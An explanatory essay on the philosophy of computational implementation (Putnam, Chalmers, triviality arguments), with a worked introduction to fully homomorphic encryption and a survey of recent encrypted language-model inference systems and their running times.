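# Does an encrypted or obfuscated computation still implement the original algorithm?

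## When a physical system counts as running a computation

A computer can run a program on data it cannot decrypt. In fully homomorphic encryption, the owner of the data encrypts an input with a secret key and sends the result, a string of random-looking numbers, to another machine. That machine adds and multiplies the numbers following a fixed procedure and returns more random-looking numbers, which the owner decrypts to get the correct answer. Did the machine run the original program? It did all the computation between encryption and decryption, but nobody inspecting its memory without the key could have found the program's variables.

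The question is about implementation, the relation that holds when a physical system runs a given abstract computation. The mathematics of computing does not cover this relation. It treats a program as an abstract object, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* treats the link between such objects and actual machines as a separate question. Philosophers of mind have done most of the work on it, because many of them believe that a brain has a mind because of the computation it implements. But showing that a machine implements a program, even one copied from a brain, does not settle whether anything is conscious. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher Chalmers (1996) calls his own theory of implementation only half the story about minds, and the easy half.

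### The mapping account

Most theories of implementation start from a function f that takes each physical state of a system to a state of the computation. Write φ for what physics does to the system in one tick of time, and δ for the rule that takes the computation one step forward. The function f is an implementation map if, for every relevant physical state p,

f(φ(p)) = δ(f(p)).

On the left, the system changes physically and the map then translates its new state. On the right, the map translates the starting state and the computation then takes its step on paper. Both must give the same result. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute, so this requirement is called the "commuting condition". The mapping account is the view that a system implements a computation if some suitable map satisfies this condition.

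A two-bit counter is a simple example. The abstract counter has four states, 0 to 3, and one rule, which is to add one, except that 3 goes back to 0. Suppose a circuit has two wires, each at either a low or a high voltage when the clock ticks. The map assigns 0 to low and 1 to high, and treats the pair as a binary number. If the left wire is low and the right wire is high, the map gives 1. At the next tick, the left wire goes high and the right wire goes low, so the map gives 2, which is the state the rule produces from 1. The same check succeeds for the other three states, so the circuit implements the counter.

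Every implementation map groups many physical states together and ignores the differences between them. A wire counts as high at either 3.1 or 3.3 volts, and under countless different arrangements of its electrons. Much of the dispute over implementation is about which groupings to allow.

In a different circuit, called a twisted-ring counter, the left wire takes the right wire's old value at each tick, and the right wire takes the opposite of the left wire's old value. Starting from low-low, the circuit passes through low-high, high-high and high-low, then repeats. Mapping these four states to 0, 1, 2 and 3 satisfies the commuting condition, so this circuit is also a counter. But the lower bit of the count is no longer on any one wire; it is 1 when the two wires differ and 0 when they agree.

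### One function, many algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a particular procedure for computing that output. A machine can multiply 17 by 24 by adding 17 repeatedly or by long multiplication, and the answer alone does not show which method it used. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014), in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, a review of Buechner's book, point out that different algorithms can compute the same function even when the machine's architecture and the programming language are fixed.

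Chalmers gives an extreme example of two automata that compute the same function. One outputs zero whatever input it receives. The other exhaustively tests whether an input number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. Their outputs are indistinguishable, but the second automaton does much more internal processing.

The mapping account can separate such cases because the commuting condition applies at every step and not just at the ends. That matters for encrypted computing. A key-holder who decrypts a correct answer has learned that the machine and the decryption, taken together, computed the right function. Whether the machine implemented the original algorithm depends on what its intermediate states were, and on which maps one accepts as a fair reading of them. (Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function while its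 workings become hard to recover, puts pressure on the same distinction.)

### Putnam's argument

The problem with the mapping account is that mappings are easy to find. Hilary Putnam, once a leading advocate of the computational view of mind, argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving among them. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, which includes nearly everything. Chalmers reproduces the proof with Putnam's own numbers.

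Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it and altering it. For the period from 12:00 to 12:07, s₁ is the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ is the set for the second, and so on to s₇. These sets do not overlap, because no total state recurs.

Putnam picks an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it must go ABABABA. The rock counts as being in physical state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in physical state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Mapping a to A and b to B turns the rock's sequence a, b, a, b, a, b, a into ABABABA, so the physical change matches the automaton's rule each time the minute changes.

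The choice of automaton made no difference. Mapping s₁ and s₅ to 0, s₂ and s₆ to 1, s₃ and s₇ to 2, and s₄ to 3 gives the two-bit counter. A longer computation needs a finer division of the time and a longer list. The philosopher John Searle argued less formally for a similar conclusion, claiming that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar. Such arguments, called triviality arguments, conclude that almost any object implements almost any computation if there are no limits on the map.

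In Putnam's construction, the computing happens before the map is written. To write the map, someone has to know the order in which the automaton visits its states, so they must already have run the automaton some other way. The rock supplies a succession of distinguishable moments, which a wristwatch would supply just as well. Suppose the automaton searches for the next prime after some large number. Someone who inspects the rock at 12:06 learns the time, then looks up the prime in the map, where it appears because the map's writer had already found it. For the counter circuit, by contrast, we fix the map once (high means 1), and it keeps giving correct counts at ticks that nobody has worked out in advance.

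One could instead attack the physics in Putnam's proof. Hensel and Miłkowski report Buechner's argument against its no-repetition principle. If the principle is a law of nature, it either covers only a small fraction of open systems or conflicts with mathematical facts about classical mechanics. If it is not a law, the counterfactual claims that the proof needs can be false. Chalmers grants the principle. He seems right that, even if it failed for some systems, the result that every system that does not repeat itself implements every automaton would be strong enough to worry about. It is better to look for the proof's fault in how freely it lets us map physical states to computational states.

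### What the system would have done

Attempts to restrict that freedom have gone on for more than thirty years. According to *Computation in Context* (2024), none has clearly prevailed over the others.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches only a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states on one run, and not the rest of its structure. For a rule that takes A to B, he requires that if the system were in a state that maps to A, it would go into a state that maps to B, however it had reached the first state. The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, if its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, they might have pushed it into a condition that the map does not cover. Second, an automaton usually has states that a given run never visits. If the rules also take C to D but the run never reaches C, nothing about the rock corresponds to C.

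In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) settles for this weaker result, that every open system implements the trace over a finite period. Much then depends on whether a trace is enough to count as running the computation. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin that it is hard to believe a conscious experience in a machine would change if someone jammed a part that was idle anyway. That may be right, but it is evidence about what experience depends on. Someone could accept it and still hold, as Chalmers does, that being organised as a given computation consists partly in what the machine would have done in other circumstances.

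Chalmers shows that the counterfactual requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock has a clock, a part that reliably runs through a long sequence of states regardless of outside conditions, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. Let [i, j] stand for clock state i and dial setting j. We can map [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on to the states of the automaton's actual run. If that run leaves out some state P, we map [1,2] to P and [2,2], [3,2] and so on to the states that follow P, and we repeat this with further dial settings until every state is covered. All the required counterfactuals then hold, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

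Input makes this harder, because the automaton's path can then branch. But suppose the object also records every input it receives. Each possible record is a distinct physical state, which can be mapped to the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. A machine that always outputs zero therefore implements the prime-tester if it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but says that, for simple automata like these, "we are stuck with it." As before, whoever draws up the map has to do the prime-testing.

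### Separate parts for separate parts of the state

His answer is to divide a computational state into a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. He calls this model a combinatorial state automaton. Its rules determine each component's next value from the current values of the components and the input. To implement it, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and all the conditionals must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

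This rules out trivial constructions. An object that only keeps a record in each of its parts fails when the parts are recombined, because the next value of one part should depend on the others. A false implementation can avoid this failure only if every part records the whole previous state of every part. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could qualify in that way. He still considers the mere logical possibility a defect, and suggests that a complete theory would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, though he does not claim to know how to specify it.

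Chalmers's test can also be too strict. The twisted-ring counter fails it if we describe the abstract counter as two separate bits and take the two wires as the regions, because the lower bit of a count has to flip at every tick and neither wire does. Yet the circuit counts correctly. Chalmers recognizes the problem in the case of virtual memory, where a computer stores a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it again. He tentatively proposes a two-stage definition, in which the system implements a more complicated automaton under the strict rules and that automaton bears an appropriate mathematical relation to the original one. This definition works for the twisted ring, where the relation amounts to checking whether the wires agree.

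An encrypted computation can be analyzed in the same two stages. The first is whether the machine implements a long sequence of arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and it does, however strict the rules for implementation are. The second is whether that arithmetic is appropriately related to the original program. If any mathematical relation counts as appropriate, Putnam's construction can be repeated at this stage. The proposal therefore moves the problem to the second stage, where it is more tractable, but does not solve it.

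These accounts still allow a single system to implement several computations at once, as a computer running two programs does. Chalmers accepts this and objects only to the claim that every system implements every computation. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to block universal implementation are still consistent with a weaker result about simultaneous implementation.

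### Which physical states belong together

Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 version of the triviality argument, which Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* sets out in detail, treats a bucket of water as a simple vending machine. The machine sells a Coke for 15 cents, takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, and has three states: empty, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. Each coin dropped into the water puts it into a new state that depends on all the coins before it, and the ripples disturb the air at the surface in a way unique to that history. A device above the water sorts the disturbances into three groups, which stand for "nothing yet", "Coke" and "Coke and 5 cents change". If the sorting is right, the bucket and device give the same outputs as the vending machine, and would have done so for any order of coins within the period.

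Godfrey-Smith, as Schiller quotes him, says there has to be some constraint on which physical states a map groups together. The obvious constraint is that the states be physically alike. The two voltages that count as high in the counter are alike, but the water after two 5-cent coins and the water after one 10-cent coin, which both have to count as "holding 10 cents", have little in common except that the sorting device treats them the same. A brass calculator and a silicon one could still implement the same algorithm under this rule, since it only compares states within one system.

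Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings of physical states, so he puts no weight on objections that a grouping is unnatural. Schiller tries to draw such a line by counting two physical states as the same computational state only if swapping them within the system would leave its pattern of behaviour intact. A circuit still counts as before if 3.1 volts is swapped for 3.3, but swapping two states of the water produces different ripples, so someone would have to rebuild the sorting device to get the right drinks out. This test improves on appeals to naturalness, but it may be too strict for systems that change over time. A person's brain might well carry out the same step of mental arithmetic at eight and at eighty, with its tissue in quite different condition. Encryption is a harder case still, because a good scheme is designed to remove any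 visible likeness among the encrypted forms of the same value.

### Limits on the map itself

Another approach places no conditions on the physical states and instead considers how much computation the map requires. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates it with a waterfall. Physics takes each of n possible initial states of the water to a different final state, so with suitable labels for the initial and final states, the waterfall can carry out any permutation of the numbers 1 to n, including one that encodes good chess moves. To use the waterfall to play chess, someone would need an efficient procedure for turning a position into a state of the water, and another for reading a move off the final state. Aaronson expects that, for any reasonable choice of procedures, the procedures themselves would do all the chess computation. He conjectures that any chess algorithm that consults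 a waterfall can be matched by an equally good one that does not, with similar demands on time and memory, but nobody has proved this.

This suggests a test that doesn't depend on an observer's opinion, which is whether the answer becomes harder to find without the physical system. The rock fails this test because the table that matches its states to steps of the computation would work just as well with the states of a watch.

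Aaronson supports the idea with an example from complexity theory. A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. To show that a problem is among the hardest of these, theorists usually translate all the others into it. But if the translation may itself take polynomial time, every problem qualifies as hardest, because the translator can ignore the target and solve the original problem alone. Theorists therefore allow only weaker translators, such as ones with a very small working memory. Aaronson concludes that, similarly, a claimed equivalence between a waterfall and a chess program has content only if it can be shown using methods too weak to solve either problem.

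Buechner reaches a related position by starting from Putnam's view. According to Hensel and Miłkowski's summary, he argues that if an unrestricted map were enough for computing, every function would take the same time to compute, which contradicts established results in complexity theory. He makes a similar objection, based on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string), to a variant he calls step-function triviality. A defender of Putnam could answer that those theorems apply to abstract machines with fixed rules, not to physical objects such as rocks. The argument therefore seems stronger as a reason to restrict maps than as a refutation of Putnam.

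A complexity-bounded criterion accepts only maps that are short to describe, quick to compute, or both. Putnam's table is quick to consult, but it is as long as the run it describes. The instruction "try every possible key until the text makes sense" fits on one line, but carrying it out could take longer than the age of the universe. Computing time also has to be measured over a growing family of cases, because a table of fixed size can cover any single finite run. For example, perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is a constant, it formally counts as "polynomial", even though the computation is infeasible in practice.

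For encrypted data, the limit must also specify whether the map from physical states to program states may contain the secret key. Decryption is a short, fast calculation with the key but, as far as anyone knows, requires an infeasible search without it. The same map is therefore easy or infeasible to compute depending on whether the key, a few thousand bits long, counts as part of the map, part of the machine, or neither.

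## How homomorphic encryption computes on data it cannot read

Encryption turns plaintext, which is readable data, into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the secret key. A machine can store or send ordinary ciphertext, but it cannot do useful computation on the encrypted data. Gentry (2022), in *Homomorphic encryption*, a survey for mathematicians, traces the idea of making such computation possible to 1978. The cryptographers Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos knew that in RSA, a scheme two of them had helped to introduce the year before, multiplying two ciphertexts also multiplies the messages they encrypt. They wondered whether another scheme might allow any calculation. Their candidates were easy to break, and Gentry constructed the first plausibly secure scheme of this kind in 2009.

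### Four procedures and an equation

A homomorphic encryption scheme consists of four procedures. Key generation uses random numbers to produce a secret key, which the owner of the data keeps, along with an encryption key and a public evaluation key. Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, using the encryption key and some fresh randomness. Evaluation takes the evaluation key, a function f and one or more ciphertexts, and produces a new ciphertext. Decryption uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into a message. With the keys left out of the notation, the scheme is correct if

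Dec(Eval(f, c)) = f(Dec(c)).

On the left, the machine computes on the ciphertext c and the owner decrypts the result. On the right, the owner decrypts c and then computes f on the plaintext. A scheme is fully homomorphic if the two sides agree for every computation and the encrypted results can serve as inputs to further computations indefinitely. A further requirement, compactness, prevents the computation from being left to the decryption step.

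The equation has the same form as the commuting condition in the mapping account. Evaluation corresponds to the physical change, f to the computation's rule, and decryption to the implementation map. Mathematicians call a map that preserves operations in this way a homomorphism. Gentry describes homomorphic encryption as a "hardened" homomorphism. Anyone can carry out the operations on plaintexts and can quickly carry out the matching operations on ciphertexts, but it is infeasible to get from the ciphertexts to the plaintexts without the key.

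Goldwasser and Micali's scheme of 1982 is a simple example. The owner picks two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, publishes their product, 77, and keeps the 7 secret. The possible messages are 1 and −1. To encrypt 1, one squares a random number and takes the remainder modulo 77. To encrypt −1, one does the same but also multiplies by 6, a public number chosen because no square leaves a remainder of 6 modulo 7 or modulo 11. For example, 6 × 2² = 24 and 6 × 3² = 54 both encrypt −1. Their product is 1,296, which has a remainder of 64 modulo 77. The owner decrypts 64 by checking whether it is a square modulo 7. Its remainder is 1, which is a square, so the message is 1, the product of −1 and −1. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart faster than by factoring the public number.

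This scheme can only multiply, which is not enough to build every computation. The bit operations XOR and AND are enough if the constant 1 is also available. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ, and AND gives 1 when both bits are 1.

### A scheme small enough to work by hand

In the following scheme, the secret key is the odd number 101. To encrypt a bit m, the owner picks random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and computes

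c = 101q + 2r + m.

To decrypt c, the owner takes its remainder modulo 101, a number from 0 to 100. An even remainder means 0 and an odd one means 1.

With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 6 + 1 = 714. With q = 5 and r = 2, the same bit becomes 505 + 4 + 1 = 510. The remainders are 7 and 5, both odd, so both ciphertexts decrypt to 1.

A machine that does not know the number 101 can add these ciphertexts to get 1,224. The owner divides by 101, gets a remainder of 12, which is even, and reads 0, the value of 1 XOR 1. The machine can also multiply the ciphertexts to get 364,140. This leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the owner reads 1, the value of 1 AND 1. To flip a bit, the machine adds 1 to its ciphertext. For example, adding 1 to 714 gives 715, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the owner reads 0 instead of 1.

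Cryptographers call the remainder 2r + m the noise of the ciphertext. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise (7 + 5 = 12), and multiplying them multiplies it (7 × 5 = 35). The multiples of 101 drop out when the owner takes the remainder, leaving the combined noise. The parity of a sum of two whole numbers is the XOR of their parities, and the parity of their product is the AND.

Decryption fails after one more multiplication. Multiplying 364,140 by 510 gives 185,711,400, which should decrypt to 1, since 1 AND 1 AND 1 is 1. The noise is now 35 × 5 = 175, which is odd, as it should be for a 1. But 175 is larger than the key, 101, so the owner gets a remainder of 175 − 101 = 74. Subtracting the odd key has made the result even, so the owner reads 0. The owner cannot detect the error from the ciphertext or the remainder. Decryption therefore satisfies the commuting condition only while the noise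 stays below the key.

A longer key allows more multiplications, but there is still a limit. In a full-size version of the scheme, the key might have 10,000 bits and fresh noise 100 bits, which leaves room to multiply nearly 100 ciphertexts together. With matching settings for q, a single encrypted bit takes up around ten billion bits, or more than a gigabyte.

### Removing the noise without decrypting

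The owner could remove the noise by decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting the result again, but then the machine would have to keep sending its work back. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, relies on decryption being a computation itself. Decryption takes the bits of a ciphertext and the key and produces a message, so it can be written as a circuit of XORs and ANDs, which a homomorphic scheme can run on encrypted inputs.

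Suppose a noisy ciphertext c encrypts the bit 1. The owner has already given the machine an encrypted copy of each bit of the secret key. In the toy scheme, the key 101 is 1100101 in binary, so the machine has seven of these ciphertexts. It homomorphically evaluates the decryption circuit on them and the bits of c, which are not secret. By the correctness equation, the output encrypts what the circuit would have produced from the real key, which is 1. The noise in this new ciphertext comes only from running the decryption circuit, however noisy c was, because decryption removes the old noise.

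This works only if c still decrypts correctly. Bootstrapping the ciphertext that left 74 would give a clean encryption of the wrong bit. The scheme must also be able to run its own decryption circuit with room left for at least one more operation, or the computation would never advance. A key of 101 is far too small for that, and even the full-size integer scheme falls slightly short. The solution is to publish a long list of numbers, a secret few of which add up almost exactly to 1 divided by the key. Decryption then needs a short sum instead of a long multiplication, but security depends on the extra assumption that nobody can feasibly pick out those few numbers.

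Bootstrapping also requires the evaluation key to contain an encrypted copy of the secret key. If the owner encrypts the secret key under itself, the scheme's security also depends on the assumption that publishing this copy is safe, which is called circular security. The owner can avoid this assumption by encrypting the first key under a second, the second under a third, and so on, but this chain limits how long the computation can be. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) assume circular security for their text-generation system and note that every deployment that bootstraps does the same.

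The machine's memory therefore contains the secret key, but in a form that only someone who already has the key can read. Even if a criterion for implementation let a map use anything stored in the machine, this copy would not help the map.

### What "cannot read" means

The standard definition of security for an encryption scheme is semantic security, which is stated as a game. A challenger secretly flips a coin. An attacker, who has all the public keys, submits pairs of messages. The challenger encrypts the first message in every pair if the coin came up heads, or the second if it came up tails, and sends the results to the attacker, who then guesses the coin. The scheme is semantically secure if no attacker running in polynomial time can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c as λ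 grows, where λ is the security parameter that sets the length of the keys.

An attacker could win this game against any scheme that always encrypted a given message in the same way. The attacker would submit the pair (0, 0) and get back an encryption of 0, then submit (0, 1) and check whether the ciphertext was the same. Encryption therefore has to be random, with many possible ciphertexts for each message.

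In the toy scheme, q and r supply the randomness, and r also helps hide the key. Without r, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of the key, such as 707 and 505, and anyone could recover the key, 101, by using Euclid's method to find their greatest common divisor. With a little noise from r, 0 might instead be encrypted as 711 and 507, whose greatest common divisor is 3.

Finding a number from a collection of its near-multiples is thought to be hard at full size, but nobody has proved it. Most current schemes depend instead on a problem called learning with errors, which is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. This problem is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Cryptographers can prove that anyone who broke a given scheme could also solve its underlying problem,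 but they can't prove that the problem is hard. As Gentry points out, we don't even know that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. An argument about implementation that assumes a decryption map is infeasible to find therefore relies on a well-tested but unproven conjecture.

Semantic security also concerns how much computation it takes to find the plaintext, not whether the information is there. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible secret key until one matched the public keys, then decrypt everything. The ciphertext and public keys together leave only one possible plaintext, except in special schemes where one ciphertext can be decrypted in two ways.

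Homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the program. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server stores the language model's weights in readable form, and whoever runs the server can know every operation it performs. Yet under the usual assumptions, everything on the server, including all the intermediate ciphertexts, is computationally indistinguishable from the same keys together with encryptions of zero. The operator therefore cannot tell a real prompt from a blank one. To hide the program too, its owner can encrypt it as data and have the server evaluate a general-purpose circuit that runs any program up to a certain size.

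### The same circuit for every input

An ordinary program makes decisions as it goes. An encrypted one cannot, because choosing a branch would require knowing a value that the encryption hides. The programmer has to replace "if x then A else B" with the formula

xA + (1 − x)B,

which equals A when x is 1 and B when x is 0. The machine computes both A and B every time, and multiplying by an encrypted 0 cancels the one that isn't wanted.

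Loops have the same problem. To test whether 91 is prime, an ordinary program might divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at 7, which divides it exactly. An encrypted version for numbers below 256 has to try every divisor from 2 to 15, whatever the number is, and record in an encrypted flag whether any of them worked. Stopping early would reveal something about the number. The size of the output has to be fixed in advance for the same reason.

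Searching is much slower on encrypted data. A binary search finds a name in a sorted list of a million by checking about 20 entries, but an encrypted search has to process every entry, since skipping one would reveal that it was irrelevant. When Kanpak and Unat's system picks the next token (a word or piece of a word), it produces an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other candidate, then multiplies that list by the model's whole table of tokens. The system skips some work, but only where public facts, such as the length of the text so far, show that the result cannot matter.

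The prime-tester that stops at 7 and the one that continues to 15 compute the same function by different steps, and the encrypted machine implements at best the second. So if a program has many branches, the programmer replaces the original algorithm with a different one before encrypting anything. The change is much smaller for a computation that already performs the same operations on every input, as most neural networks do.

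### How large a network has run under encryption

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme named after its designers, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It packs thousands of real numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. CKKS results are approximate, so the correctness equation holds only up to a small error. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels, and bootstrapping restores them.

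Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the field, count 20 CKKS-based systems that have run language models with up to 8 billion parameters from start to finish. They estimate that encrypted computation takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation, so a one-second task would take nearly three hours. They judge the method feasible in principle but still impractical for many applications where a person is waiting for an answer.

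The times below are for versions of Llama, a family of open language models from Meta, and for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from OpenAI. Processing a prompt and generating new text are separate stages, and some systems perform only the first.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) handled the longest input but encrypted only the last part of it, on the assumption that much of a long prompt is not sensitive. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) sped up generation by storing encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor (GPU). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a compiler that divides the work among several GPUs.

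| Source | Model | Encrypted work | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 prompt tokens | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 s, then 33 s per new token |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Generating one token | GPU | Under 100 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 prompt tokens | 1 H100 GPU | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 prompt tokens | 1 H100 GPU | 94.5 s |
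| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 prompt tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Prompt, then the whole generation loop | 1 H100 GPU | 4,630 s, then 544 s per new token |

Encrypted inference is clearly getting faster, although the reported times are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in their settings and in what their times include. According to Park et al., a 2025 system by Jayashankar et al. needed 295 seconds on eight H100s to process 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B. You et al. report 25.3 seconds for the same model, number of tokens and type of hardware.

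These networks only approximate the originals. CKKS can add and multiply, but a language model also uses exponentials, division and square roots, which the designers replace with polynomials. A polynomial can closely match such a function over a limited range but be badly wrong outside it. Fan and colleagues set the ranges by running the model on sample text and adding a safety margin, but they acknowledge that future inputs may still fall outside them. If implementing an algorithm depends partly on what a system would do with other inputs, as Chalmers holds, then such a network matches the original only within those ranges.

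The match seems good within that range. When Fan and colleagues ran the polynomial version without encryption, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. Their preprint has a placeholder instead of a perplexity figure for the encrypted run, though in a separate test all three encrypted runs produced the expected next token. Many systems depart further from the original. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of implementations encrypted the whole prompt and ran a standard model without retraining it or changing its structure.

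Earlier text-generation systems split the algorithm between the server and the user's computer. The server computed a score for every possible next token and sent the encrypted scores to the user's computer, which decrypted them, chose a token and sent it back encrypted. The model's loop therefore ran partly in plaintext on the user's computer. With Kanpak and Unat's system, the user sends one encrypted prompt and can go offline until the text is finished. The server performs every step from prompt to output without having the secret key in usable form. For GPT-2 small, this takes 1,072 bootstraps per token at about 0.37 seconds each, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the running time. For Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat project about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token, even with a text only 32 tokens long.

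## An encrypted computation whose key is at hand

Suppose a server runs an encrypted program, and the owner has left the secret key on a card beside it. Anyone in the room can copy a number from the server's memory and decrypt it. So if a criterion for implementation excludes this case, secrecy can't be the reason.

The two-bit counter adds one by flipping its low bit and replacing its high bit with the XOR of the two old bits. In the toy scheme whose key is 101, the server flips a bit by adding 1 to its ciphertext and computes an XOR by adding two ciphertexts. In this example, the high bit starts as 406, an encryption of 0, and the low bit starts as 510, an encryption of 1.

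| Tick | High-bit ciphertext | Low-bit ciphertext | Remainders | Bits | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406 | 510 | 2, 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 916 | 511 | 7, 6 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,427 | 512 | 13, 7 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,939 | 513 | 20, 8 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,452 | 514 | 28, 9 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The server performs only the additions in the two ciphertext columns, and someone with the card can fill in the rest. The count stays correct for ten ticks. On the eleventh, the noise in the high bit reaches 112, which is more than the key, and the card-holder reads 2 instead of 0. A full-size system would bootstrap before that happened.

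### Decryption as the implementation map

One gets the count from the server's hardware by translating the voltages into numbers, dividing each number by 101 and noting whether the remainder is odd or even. Together these operations form a function f from physical states to counter states. If φ is one round of additions and δ is the rule "add one", then f(φ(p)) = δ(f(p)) in every row of the table. The same holds for other programs, because the correctness equation, applied one step at a time, is the commuting condition with decryption as the implementation map. *Representation biases* (2025), which examines how well we can understand a system by analyzing its internal representations, uses homomorphic encryption as its extreme case. Each encrypted step decrypts to the matching step of the original computation, but the patterns in the machine need not resemble the original's at all.

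Brakerski (2018) points out in *Fundamentals of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the basic definition of homomorphic encryption only requires the final ciphertext to decrypt to the right answer. That ciphertext may look nothing like a fresh one, and the server may be unable to compute on it any further. The definition therefore guarantees the same function from input to output, but not this step-by-step match. The commuting condition needs what Gentry calls an unbounded scheme, in which the inputs and outputs of every operation belong to the same set of ciphertexts.

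An intermediate kind of encryption, called leveled, uses a separate key for each stage of the computation. The map then has to include a list of keys that grows with the length of the run, as Putnam's table did. Unlike the entries in that table, the keys do not depend on what happens during the run. The owner draws them all in advance, without knowing the input, and can generate them from one short random seed.

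Some of the server's activity, such as bootstrapping, which leaves every encrypted bit unchanged, matches no step of the program. This is no reason to reject the map. Ordinary memory chips also rewrite every stored bit many times a second, because the charge leaks away, and we still read a program's state from them.

### How much of the work the decoder does

A map can satisfy the commuting condition and still do all the computing itself. Brakerski describes a degenerate scheme that anyone can build from any secure public-key encryption. Its evaluation procedure is

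Eval(f, c) = (f, c).

The server attaches a description of f to the ciphertext c and returns both. The decryption algorithm decrypts c and then applies f to the result. This satisfies the correctness equation for every function, although the server has computed nothing.

We can make the degenerate scheme work step by step by having the server put a tally mark next to the ciphertext at each tick. The map decrypts the starting state and then applies the program's rule once for each mark. This map passes several of the tests that Putnam's rock fails. It is short, it gives correct states at ticks that nobody has worked out in advance, and it would have given correct states for any other starting ciphertext. The problem shows only in its running time. For a program with no shortcuts, decoding the millionth state takes a million steps of the program. Someone using the map has to run the program,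 whereas with Putnam's rock someone runs the automaton before writing the map. A complexity-bounded criterion therefore needs to limit the map's running time as well as its length, since a limit on length alone excludes the rock's map but not this one.

Cryptographers exclude the degenerate scheme by requiring compactness. Under Brakerski's formal definition, decryption runs in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the length of the ciphertext, and the length of the evaluated ciphertext doesn't depend on the complexity of f except through the length of the output. So for outputs of the same length, the decoder's work stays the same whether the server ran for a second or a year. Compactness was a large part of what made Gentry's construction new. In *Homomorphic Encryption*, Halevi (2017) traces non-compact schemes that handle every function to techniques from the early 1980s.

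Compactness answers the worry about Aaronson's waterfall, where the procedures for putting in a chess position and reading out a move may be doing all the computation needed to choose the move. Suppose that every method of computing f takes at least a trillion steps, and that making the keys, encrypting the input and decrypting the output take ten million steps in total. Those procedures and the evaluation together form a method of computing f, so the evaluation must take at least 999,990,000,000 steps. This argument holds even if the encryption is insecure, but it assumes a lower bound on the difficulty of f. Such a bound is rarely available for a particular function, though complexity theorists have proved that functions with such bounds exist. The argument also concerns only the amount of work, so the server could have computed f by an algorithm quite different from the original.

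The toy scheme isn't strictly compact. As Halevi notes, its ciphertexts grow with each multiplication, and the earlier product of 714 and 510 was 364,140. The fix is to publish some near-multiples of the key that encrypt 0 and let the server subtract them. Subtracting 353,603, which is 3,501 × 101 + 2, leaves 10,537, and then subtracting 10,102 leaves 435. The ciphertext is back to three digits, and it still decrypts to 1 because its remainder, 31, is odd.

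The subtraction also removes a second working counter from the table above. If we ignore the key and read the last binary digit of each ciphertext, the rows give 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, one step behind the first counter. Subtracting odd numbers such as 353,603 scrambles those digits.

Even without the fix, the decoder would not be doing the server's work. Dividing a longer number by 101 takes longer, but the division contains none of the program's ANDs and XORs. Compactness is enough to show that the decoder isn't running the program, but a scheme can lack compactness for other reasons.

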